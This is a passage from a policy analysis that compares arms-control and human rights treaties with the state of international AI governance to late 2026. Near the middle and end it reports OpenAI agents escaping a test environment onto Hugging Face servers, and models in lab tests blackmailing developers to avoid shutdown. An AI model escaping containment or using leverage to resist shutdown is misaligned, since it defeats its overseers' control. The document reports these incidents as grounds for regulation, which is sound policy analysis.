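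The inspection system is also in trouble. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in, striking nuclear sites the IAEA was responsible for inspecting. *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (Arete News, 2026) reports that the IAEA has since lost "continuity of knowledge" over Iran's enriched uranium, meaning inspectors can no longer account for all of it. Iran says the war made inspections impossible.

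Bombing can destroy equipment, but it can also leave inspectors knowing less than they did before. A treaty on AI or pathogens that allows attacks on dangerous facilities, as MIRI's draft does, would carry this risk.

The dispute over Iran also prevented agreement at the NPT's review conference in May 2026. According to Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), diplomats from 130 countries debated for four weeks. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the final draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the text forward because he saw no consensus. The 2015 conference had also failed, over a proposed meeting on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, as had the 2022 conference,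 over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant.

Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) draws the narrower lesson that these conferences should not focus on regional issues. A failed conference does not release any member from the treaty, and inspections continue in most countries. But members have not agreed on a final document since 2010.

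### Human rights statements on nuclear weapons

In its General comment No. 14, adopted in 1984, the UN Human Rights Committee said that designing, testing, making, possessing and deploying nuclear weapons were among the greatest threats to the right to life. It concluded that their production, testing, possession, deployment and use "should be prohibited and recognized as crimes against humanity".

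General comment No. 36, which replaced it in 2018, is more cautious. The Committee now says that using weapons of mass destruction, or threatening to use them, cannot be reconciled with the right to life and "may amount to a crime under international law", but it no longer describes possession as a crime. It says states must stop the spread of these weapons, refrain from developing them, destroy their stockpiles and compensate victims of testing or use, all "in accordance with their international obligations". A nuclear power can read that phrase as leaving its duties as they stand under the NPT.

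The International Court of Justice did not go as far as the 1984 comment either in its 1996 opinion. It found that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but could not decide whether a state might lawfully use them when its own survival was at stake.

It is hard to find any weapon that a government gave up because of these statements. Eight of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except China, have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so the Committee can question them about their arsenals. The number of warheads rose for two years after the 1984 comment, then fell because the Cold War ended and the two largest nuclear powers signed treaties that limited their arsenals and allowed inspections.

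North Korea's attempts to leave a human rights treaty and an arms control treaty allow a direct comparison of the two. In 1997 it tried to withdraw from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but the Human Rights Committee replied that it could not, because the Covenant has no exit clause. North Korea sent the Committee a report in 2000. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does have an exit clause, and North Korea invoked it in 2003. The human rights treaty was better at keeping North Korea formally bound, but a UN commission of inquiry found in 2014 that the country was committing crimes against humanity in its prison camps, so keeping a state in a treaty achieves little if nobody can inspect what that state does.

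Human rights bodies have done more for the victims of nuclear tests, whom the NPT does not mention. In 2022 the UN Human Rights Council asked its staff to help the Marshall Islands deal with the effects of American testing there. This is practical help but not a judgment against the United States, and test victims who brought their own cases to human rights bodies mostly lost.

### The ban treaty of 2017

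The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons comes closest to combining the two approaches. Its parties may not develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Campaigners won support for it by focusing on what the weapons do to people. A binding article also requires each party to provide medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support, in keeping with human rights law, to people under its jurisdiction whom nuclear weapons have harmed.

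The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons entered into force in 2021 with no nuclear-armed states as parties. It has no inspectors of its own. Parties must keep their existing IAEA inspections, and if a nuclear-armed state joined, the parties would have to choose an authority to verify that it disarmed.

The Nuclear Ban Treaty now has 101 members and signatories (countries that have signed but not yet ratified it), according to *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (Parke, 2026). Parke leads ICAN, the coalition that campaigned for the treaty. The first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026, and Arete News reports that members adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus. The declaration attacks "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", as quoted in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*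 (Jiji Press, 2026). The members will set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but they put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

Consensus was easier here than at the NPT conference because the governments that rely on nuclear weapons were absent. The ban treaty may slowly make the weapons less respectable. So far it has mostly improved the position of victims, although its members did not cause most of the harm.

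### Biological weapons and the Soviet breach

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 are the closest this field has to an experiment on inspection. Each bans an entire class of weapon and has about 190 members. Israel signed only the chemical treaty and has not ratified it, and Egypt has ratified neither.

Both treaties also define what is banned by its purpose. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a state may keep germs and toxins only in types and quantities that it can justify for peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines, so the ban covers a newly engineered virus without an amendment. These treaties show that a separate regime can cover dangers its drafters did not foresee, which supporters of human rights law cite as a strength of that law.

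The chemical and biological weapons treaties differ greatly in their means of checking compliance. According to Catherine Rhodes and Luke Kemp's 2019 survey, *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, the chemical treaty had an organisation with about 500 staff, a yearly budget of around €70 million and regular inspections, while the biological treaty had a support unit of three people. That treaty's members have since agreed to add a fourth position.

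The Soviet Union, one of the three depositary governments of the Biological Weapons Convention, exploited this weakness soon after signing. It set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that secretly developed weapons. The whole Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention but had no right under it to send inspectors, and could have complained only to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The truth later came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist at Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin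 admitted the military's responsibility for the leak in 1992. American and Russian scientists later showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

Governments spent six years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss real violators while exposing the secrets of drug companies and of its own biological defences. The Convention still has no inspectors. In 2022 its members set up a working group to look at verification again, hoping it would finish by the end of 2025. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to verify compliance with the Convention using AI, without explaining how this would work.

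The American objection to inspections has some merit, since a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory can use the same equipment. But without inspections, governments have to rely on defectors and spies. The US State Department says that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological programmes. Both deny it, and no independent body has the right to inspect them.

### Chemical weapons, with inspectors

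The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a much better record. By July 2023 its inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all the chemical weapons its members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

The problem for the Chemical Weapons Convention has been undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, but kept some. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had attacked towns with sarin and chlorine. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but this did not make the government give up its remaining weapons. After rebels overthrew President Assad in December 2024, the new authorities promised to help inspectors find what he had hidden.

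Members may also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory. None has done so, perhaps because each fears a demand in return.

The regime has still adapted. After a Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in 2018, the OPCW confirmed the substance used, and the following year its members added that family of chemicals to the list under the strictest controls. The Biological Weapons Convention offers no way to reach such a quick and widely accepted finding about a suspicious disease outbreak. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged attack, but must assemble them from a roster each time.

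The comparison makes inspection look slightly more effective than it is. Most armies had come to see chemical weapons as clumsy and of little use, so they lost less by giving them up than they would have with a weapon they valued. Chemical stockpiles are also much bulkier than germ cultures, so inspectors looking for engineered pathogens would probably miss more.

Rhodes and Kemp identify a gap in the chemical treaty. The treaty permits some toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and members disagree about which ones. In October 2002, Chechen militants took more than 900 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in a gas to knock everyone out, and about 130 hostages died. In *Finogenov v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the decision to use the gas but held that Russia had violated the right to life by planning the rescue badly and failing to investigate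 it properly. The court awarded compensation to the survivors and relatives who had sued.

The weapons treaty eliminated stockpiles that no human rights court could have found or counted, but it did not offer the victims of one particular gas the hearing they got under the human rights treaty.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. It binds all UN members, including those that never joined the weapons treaties. The Council could do the same for AI or DNA synthesis, but only if none of its five permanent members used its veto.

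### Human rights law as a limit on genetics

Europe's response to human cloning provides the clearest example of a human rights treaty that limits a technology, although cloning does not threaten humanity's survival. The Council of Europe opened the Oviedo Convention on human rights and biomedicine for signature in April 1997, two months after Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. The Convention puts the interests and welfare of the human being above the sole interest of society or science. It forbids creating human embryos for research. It allows changes to a person's genes only for medical reasons, and only if the aim is not to change their descendants' genes.

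A 1998 human rights protocol bans any attempt to create a human being who is genetically identical to another, living or dead. The ban has no exceptions, and states may not suspend it. The protocol is as precise as many technical treaties, which shows that human rights law can produce precise rules as well as broad principles. Precision was easier here because the technology was simple to describe, and a rule against copying a person needs no threshold and does not go out of date as computers improve.

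Only about 30 of the Council of Europe's 46 members have ratified the Convention, and fewer have ratified the protocol. Britain never signed the Convention, largely because British law permits embryo research that the Convention forbids. Germany never signed either, but because many Germans thought the Convention too lenient about research on people who cannot consent. The United States, Canada and Japan were free to join because they helped to draft it, but none has.

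Enforcement depends on national courts, which must be able to stop violations, award compensation and impose penalties. The Convention has no inspectors, and individuals cannot bring a claim under it to the European Court of Human Rights. Governments and the Convention's committee can ask the court to interpret the Convention. The committee made the first such request in 2019, about psychiatric treatment without consent, and the court declined to answer it.

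As far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a human being. The protocol may have done little to prevent it, because cloning is dangerous and has little commercial or military use, and Britain and many other non-members also ban it. The rule on inherited genes faced a harder test in November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. China is not a party to the Convention, but a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. The ethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, although some allowed exceptions, and that no country expressly permitted it. National laws have therefore spread much further than the treaty.

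Governments at the UN failed to agree on a worldwide treaty against cloning people, which France and Germany proposed in 2001. Almost every government opposed such cloning, so a narrow ban might have passed. But the United States, Costa Rica and others also wanted to forbid the cloning of embryos for medical research, which Britain and China allowed. After three years of argument, the General Assembly settled for a declaration in March 2005, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life", and each government can decide for itself what that covers. Britain said at once that the declaration was not binding and would not change its policy.

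Part of the difficulty was that the two sides agreed on the term "human dignity" but disagreed on whether an early embryo has it. Negotiators on AI could get stuck in the same way if they tied a ban on uncontrollable systems to a wider dispute about human values.

### Talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons find and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 framework convention with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as incendiaries and mines. A 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in war, which is an encouraging precedent. But the parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

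Informal talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014. Before the review conference of December 2021, thirty countries had called for a total ban. *The future of human rights* says Russia, the United States, India and Israel prevented negotiations from starting. In 2024, 166 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for further consultations, and only Russia, North Korea and Belarus voted against. Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by 2026.

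The next review conference took place in Geneva in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but its count included countries that were only open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

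*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for such rules, but the account is detailed. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening delegates had put all the operative parts of the proposal in brackets to mark the wording as disputed. The draft now included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday someone suggested a "framework protocol", a term that few people in the room seemed to understand. At 2 a.m. on Saturday the text still mentioned negotiating prohibitions and restrictions, but Russia reportedly objected to those words, and they had been removed by 3:30 a.m.

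The parties finally told a group of government experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

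Jurist reports that Russia contended that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. A government that wants no new limits can make the same kind of argument about human rights law. Druzin and colleagues invoke the right to life as a reason to act, but a reluctant government could cite that right as proof that no treaty is needed. Anyone who relies on existing human rights law should therefore make clear that it is a reason for more specific rules and does not replace them.

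The Human Rights Committee adopted a precautionary passage on autonomous weapons in 2018, but it has not changed this outcome. The United States and Russia are both parties to the Covenant that the Committee interprets.

The majority could now leave the consensus system and write its own treaty. Governments did this with landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, after talks under the same Convention had failed or produced too little. The landmine treaty has saved many lives, although Russia, China and the United States never joined. But after Russia invaded Ukraine, five countries that border Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. A country that feels threatened by a neighbour outside a ban is likely to reconsider the ban, especially if the weapon might decide a war.

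### Geoengineering and other gaps

Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space, has hardly any international rules of its own. A 1976 treaty bans the hostile military use of techniques that alter the environment, but not peaceful attempts to cool the climate. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity called for restraint on geoengineering that might affect biodiversity, but their decision is not binding and the United States is not a party to the convention. Governments failed to agree even on studying the subject at the UN Environment Assembly in 2019 and again in 2024. After an American start-up released balloons of sulphur dioxide from Mexico without permission, the Mexican government announced in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments. Customary law forbids a state to let its territory be used to cause serious harm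 to others, and human rights law would protect people injured by a failed experiment. Neither specifies who may decide how much to cool the planet, or who must continue the cooling once it has begun.

Rhodes and Kemp found similar gaps elsewhere. Cyberwarfare had almost no international governance in 2019 beyond a non-binding manual that only NATO members had endorsed and an agreement among six states. The climate treaties concentrate on average warming and have no procedure for a sudden collapse. No central body had the power to foresee global catastrophes or coordinate the response to them. More treaties would not necessarily help, because poorer countries already struggle to send delegates to the many existing meetings, and overlapping rules can conflict.

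One suggestion is a "tail risk treaty", under which states would agree in advance to step up action rapidly if particular warning signs appeared. This could avoid years of negotiation during a crisis. However, it works only for dangers that give a warning, and governments would have to agree beforehand on what counted as one, which members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have repeatedly failed to do in Iran's case.

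Asteroids are the exception in the survey. Space agencies share observations, warn each other and plan how to deflect an object, mostly without binding rules. Cooperation is easy because no country gains from an asteroid strike and none has to give up a weapon or an industry. But it relies heavily on a few agencies, particularly NASA, and could suffer if one of them withdrew.

Wide membership is a poor guide to how well these regimes work. The biological and chemical weapons treaties have almost the same number of members, but their records differ in most other ways, as the table shows.

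| Regime | Legal form | Verification | Membership | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Binding treaty | IAEA inspectors | About 190; India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea outside | Nine nuclear powers; inspectors have lost track of Iran's uranium |
| Nuclear ban treaty | Binding treaty with duties to victims | Existing IAEA inspections | 101 members and signatories; no nuclear power | No weapons given up; plans to help victims |
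| Human Rights Committee on nuclear weapons | Non-binding interpretation of a binding treaty | Reports by states | Eight of nine nuclear powers are in the Covenant | No visible effect on arsenals |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Binding treaty | None | About 190 | Huge Soviet breach; talks on verification unfinished |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Binding treaty | OPCW inspectors | About 190 | All declared stockpiles destroyed; Syria cheated |
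| Oviedo Convention and cloning protocol | Binding human rights treaties | National courts | About 30, fewer for the protocol | No known human clones, inside or outside |
| UN cloning declaration | Soft law | None | 84 votes for, 34 against | Governments kept their own policies |
| Autonomous weapons | No specific treaty | None | 128 in the talks | Expert group to draft a text by 2028 |
| Solar geoengineering | Scattered rules, mostly indirect | None | Varies | Private releases have begun |

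## The record with artificial intelligence up to the end of 2026

Governments have adopted dozens of texts on AI since 2019, but as of December 2026 no treaty specifically on AI is in force. The texts fall into four groups: human rights treaties, safety regulations (binding laws on how companies build, test or sell AI), soft law, and political initiatives (proposals and forums that might later lead to binding rules). Several mention loss of human control, but hardly any mention extinction.

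| Instrument | Form | Extinction | Loss of human control | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | Human rights treaty | No mention | No mention, though general duties could cover it | Not in force |
| EU AI Act | Safety regulation | No mention | Yes, for the most capable models | Partly in force |
| California's SB 53 | Safety regulation | No mention, but covers disasters with more than 50 casualties | Yes | Took effect in January 2026 |
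| OECD and UNESCO principles | Soft law | No mention | General calls for human oversight | Widely endorsed |
| Bletchley Declaration | Soft law | Mentions "catastrophic" harm | Yes | Endorsed in 2023 |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Political initiative | No rules | No rules | Both at work |
| Volker Türk's call for red lines | Political initiative | Yes, as "existential risk" | Yes | No agreement |
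| Manchester Compact | Political initiative | No mention | Yes, as its main subject | Proposal for the G20 in 2027 |

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Its members had negotiated the text with the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel but not China.

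The Council of Europe's convention on AI (2024) requires each party to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party must adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks and, where appropriate, require tests before a system's first use and after major changes. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must have enough information to contest decisions made with it and be able to complain to a national authority.

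These duties mostly apply existing law to a new technology. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) states that the drafters did not intend to create new human rights or human rights obligations. The convention sets no technical limits. Each party sets up its own independent body to oversee compliance and reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. Governments settle disputes by negotiation. The convention has no inspectors and no international complaints procedure, so someone harmed by an AI system would still have to rely on national courts and the existing human rights bodies.

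The convention's rules are strictest for public authorities and the companies that act for them. A government must also "address risks and impacts" from all other companies, either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary according to the explanatory report. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that Norway chose to apply the principles and Ukraine chose other measures. If the United States ratified the convention, it would accept some responsibility for private AI developers, even though it denies that the right to life obliges it to protect people from private parties. But it could try to meet that responsibility by asking companies for promises.

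The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to companies through its AI Act. This comes close to the combined approach, in which a human rights treaty states the aim and a technical law sets the rules and penalties. The arrangement was accidental, though, because the EU had nearly finished the Act before the Council of Europe adopted the convention.

The convention does not cover national defence. Governments may also exempt activities that protect national security, though these must still comply with human rights law. Research and development on systems that are not yet available for use is exempt too, unless testing could interfere with human rights.

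That last condition could matter a great deal. *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* (Katanich, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly controlled environment. They ran code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software, and gained full access to one of them. The incident, which came to light in July 2026, would give a government good grounds for treating tests of highly capable agents as a possible threat to outsiders, and so as covered by the convention. The training that comes before any test would be harder to bring under the convention.

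### Whether the convention covers extinction

Druzin and colleagues are right that the convention does not specifically address existential risk. Neither extinction nor loss of control appears in its articles. The negotiators were almost certainly aware of the subject, because the explanatory report lists the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 among the texts that inspired them. In that declaration, governments acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

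The treaty's general wording is still broad enough to cover extinction. Governments must match their measures to the severity and probability of harm to human rights, and the explanatory report adds that they should consider whether the harm is reversible. Killing everyone would be the most severe and least reversible violation of the right to life. The report also recommends, where appropriate, "built-in operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". Engineers worried about loss of control would want similar constraints. But the recommendation concerns systems that make or inform decisions affecting people's rights, and the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

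Article 16(4) looks like the most useful clause against an existential risk. It requires each government to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or another measure for "certain uses" of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each government decides for itself which uses are incompatible, and because the duty is only to assess, a government that held an inquiry and rejected a ban would have complied. The clause also covers only uses, whereas people who fear losing control of AI worry about what a system can do, possibly before anyone has put it to use.

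A government that wants to regulate AI to prevent human extinction can therefore cite the convention in support, but it would be hard to accuse a government of breaching it by doing nothing. The parties could fix this with a protocol, since the preamble allows for "further instruments" on specific issues. Amending the convention would be harder, because an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it.

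### Many signatures and one ratification

Albania became the twenty-first signatory to the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

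The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so it does not count towards the three. If the four missing ratifications all arrived in December 2026, the convention would enter into force in April 2027.

The United States signed the convention on the first day, under President Biden, but has not ratified it. China cannot join until the convention is in force, and then only if the parties unanimously agree to invite it. The treaty is therefore unlikely to bind either of the two leading countries in AI soon.

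Bajgar and Horenovsky hoped that human rights would be an easy basis for agreement on AI. The slow ratification is weak evidence against this, since parliaments often take years to ratify treaties that nobody opposes. The fact that the negotiators left so much to each government's choice is stronger evidence.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is a product safety law that also aims to protect fundamental rights. It applies to any company that offers AI in the EU, wherever it is based, so a European regulator can act even if the developer's home government will not.

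The best-known rules in the European Commission's *AI Act* are its bans on nine practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. Companies that break them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The bans all concern what people do with AI, so a system that could escape its developer's control would not fall under any of them unless somebody used it for a prohibited purpose.

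The rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, are more relevant to existential risk. The Act classifies the most capable of these models as posing "systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That is ten times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. A company whose model passes the Act's threshold does not need a licence, but it must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

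The Act gives little detail about what the systemic risks are. A code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, lists four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Companies that sign must decide in advance how much of each risk is acceptable and go ahead with a model only if its risks stay within that level. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act but can show compliance in another way.

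In 2026 the EU postponed part of the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The dates below come mainly from *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research briefing updated in October 2026.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Fines for breaching those duties, and most of the remaining rules |
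| December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that generates sexual images without consent or child abuse material |
| December 2027 (originally August 2026) | Rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications |
| August 2028 (originally August 2027) | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The postponement therefore affected the rules on jobs, credit and schooling, while those on loss of control kept their original dates. This gives some support to Access Now's complaint that speculative dangers draw attention away from present harms, although the rules were postponed because standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards that companies would need. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management.

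Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the EU has only given itself more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that changes that are "more cosmetic than real" have not solved that problem.

General-purpose models have no official technical standards either, and the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. It points companies to the code of practice instead, but only an official standard gives a company a legal presumption that it has complied. For loss of control, the difficulty may be that nobody yet knows what an adequate standard would contain.

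The Act has a gap similar to the convention's. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, as well as systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The code calls for signatories to assess risks throughout development, but a company that kept its most powerful model for its own research could argue that the model was never on the market. If it used that model to design the next one, the most dangerous stage of development might fall outside the Act.

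### Soft law and the summits

Soft law on AI began with general principles. The OECD adopted a set in 2019, and the 2024 revision calls for ways to override or safely shut down systems that behave in undesirable ways. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation advises against leaving life and death decisions to AI. In 2023 the G7 published a voluntary code for developers that goes further by listing weapons of mass destruction and models that copy themselves among the risks to test for.

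The first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, was about dangers of this kind. The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration. They acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through misuse or problems in controlling them.

Six months later in Seoul, sixteen companies promised governments that they would set thresholds for severe risks and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This is one of the strictest promises anyone has made about AI, but there is no penalty for breaking it, and each company sets its own thresholds.

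The later summits paid less attention to safety. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that dealt mainly with access to AI and its economic benefits. More governments signed as the declarations required less of them. The UN's cloning talks had similarly ended in a declaration that left each government to set its own policy.

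### The UN's new bodies and the two leading countries

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both bodies' mandates cover only civilian AI. The panel's 40 members serve as individual experts, and they summarise research but do not recommend policies. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. According to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026), the panel found in a preliminary report that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than the understanding needed to govern them.

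Neither body can make rules, but the new panel could give courts official scientific findings on AI, like those they already rely on in climate cases. If the panel examined loss of control in detail, a government would find it harder to dismiss the danger as speculation, and a claimant would not have to choose between rival experts.

The United States opposes this kind of global governance. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council that the country rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 it was one of two countries to vote against appointing the panel's members. President Trump had already revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. The main aim of the Trump administration's AI plan of July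 2025 is to win the AI race, although it does provide for testing frontier models for national security risks.

Individual states have gone further. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and it expressly includes a model evading its developer's control. The law is an ordinary statute that isn't based on human rights law or a treaty, and several of the leading companies have their headquarters in California.

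China says it wants global governance of AI, with the UN at its centre. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. A safety framework it published two months later discusses people losing control of AI. But neither the proposal nor the framework limits how capable a Chinese system may be, and China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, deal largely with the content of services offered to the public.

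The United States and China have agreed on one narrow point, that humans rather than AI should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this in November 2024 in a political statement with no provision for verification. Still, it suggests that human control is a more promising subject for agreement between them than human rights, on which they have argued for decades.

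### The UN human rights chief calls for red lines

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 7 September 2026 that he shared industry insiders' fear that advanced AI could pose "an existential risk to humanity", Katanich reports. He called for the countries that host AI developers or belong to their supply chains to agree on red lines, and for independent verification.

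Türk also suggested a possible red line, saying that AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off, "is AI that is too powerful". The Next Web points out that OpenAI's agents had already escaped in July and that more than one laboratory had seen blackmail in its own tests. Unlike the bans in the EU's AI Act, this red line concerns what a system does by itself. It would be difficult to draft, because a developer often finds out that a model will try to escape only after building and testing it.

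A week later Türk published an open letter, which Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) summarises. He wrote that voluntary self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient". He asked the countries that host frontier companies to verify what AI systems can do, and to make the companies report serious incidents and carry out human rights due diligence. He also urged the United States and China to align their approaches so that neither gains from looser rules. He named life, food, privacy, health and security among the rights at risk.

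The letter came out in the same week that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic. Coxon left on 8 September, warning that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that companies should pace their progress to leave time for safeguards. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with his proposal, which included outside evaluation and cooperation between governments. Türk welcomed the proposal but insisted that governments must regulate too.

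Türk's intervention weakens the idea that concern about extinction is a distraction from human rights, but it gives less support to the view that human rights law is enough. He used rights to explain why governments must act and to judge whether they have succeeded, but most of what he asked for (red lines, verification, incident reports and a common approach between rivals) belongs to a technical regime that he has no power to create.

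Türk's office can investigate, publish reports, advise governments and write to companies, as he said he would. It also provides the staff for treaty bodies such as the Human Rights Committee. It cannot enter a laboratory without permission, fine a company or order a government to pass a law.

The Human Rights Council, which is separate from his office, has 47 member states, elected by the General Assembly. It can adopt resolutions, appoint independent experts, open inquiries and review each country's record every few years. Its resolutions are not binding. The United States withdrew from the Council's work in February 2025 and did not attend its own review that November.

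The Council could most realistically contribute by repeating what it did for the right to a healthy environment, which went from a Council resolution to an International Court of Justice opinion in just under four years. A resolution stating that the right to life covers loss of control over AI could start a similar process. At that pace, the Court would issue an opinion around 2031, after the date by which the people Coxon described fear a catastrophe.

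The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. As of December 2026, no agreement was close.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree on a core principle, that humans always retain control over AI. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027 and will use it to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

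1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public know about them.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

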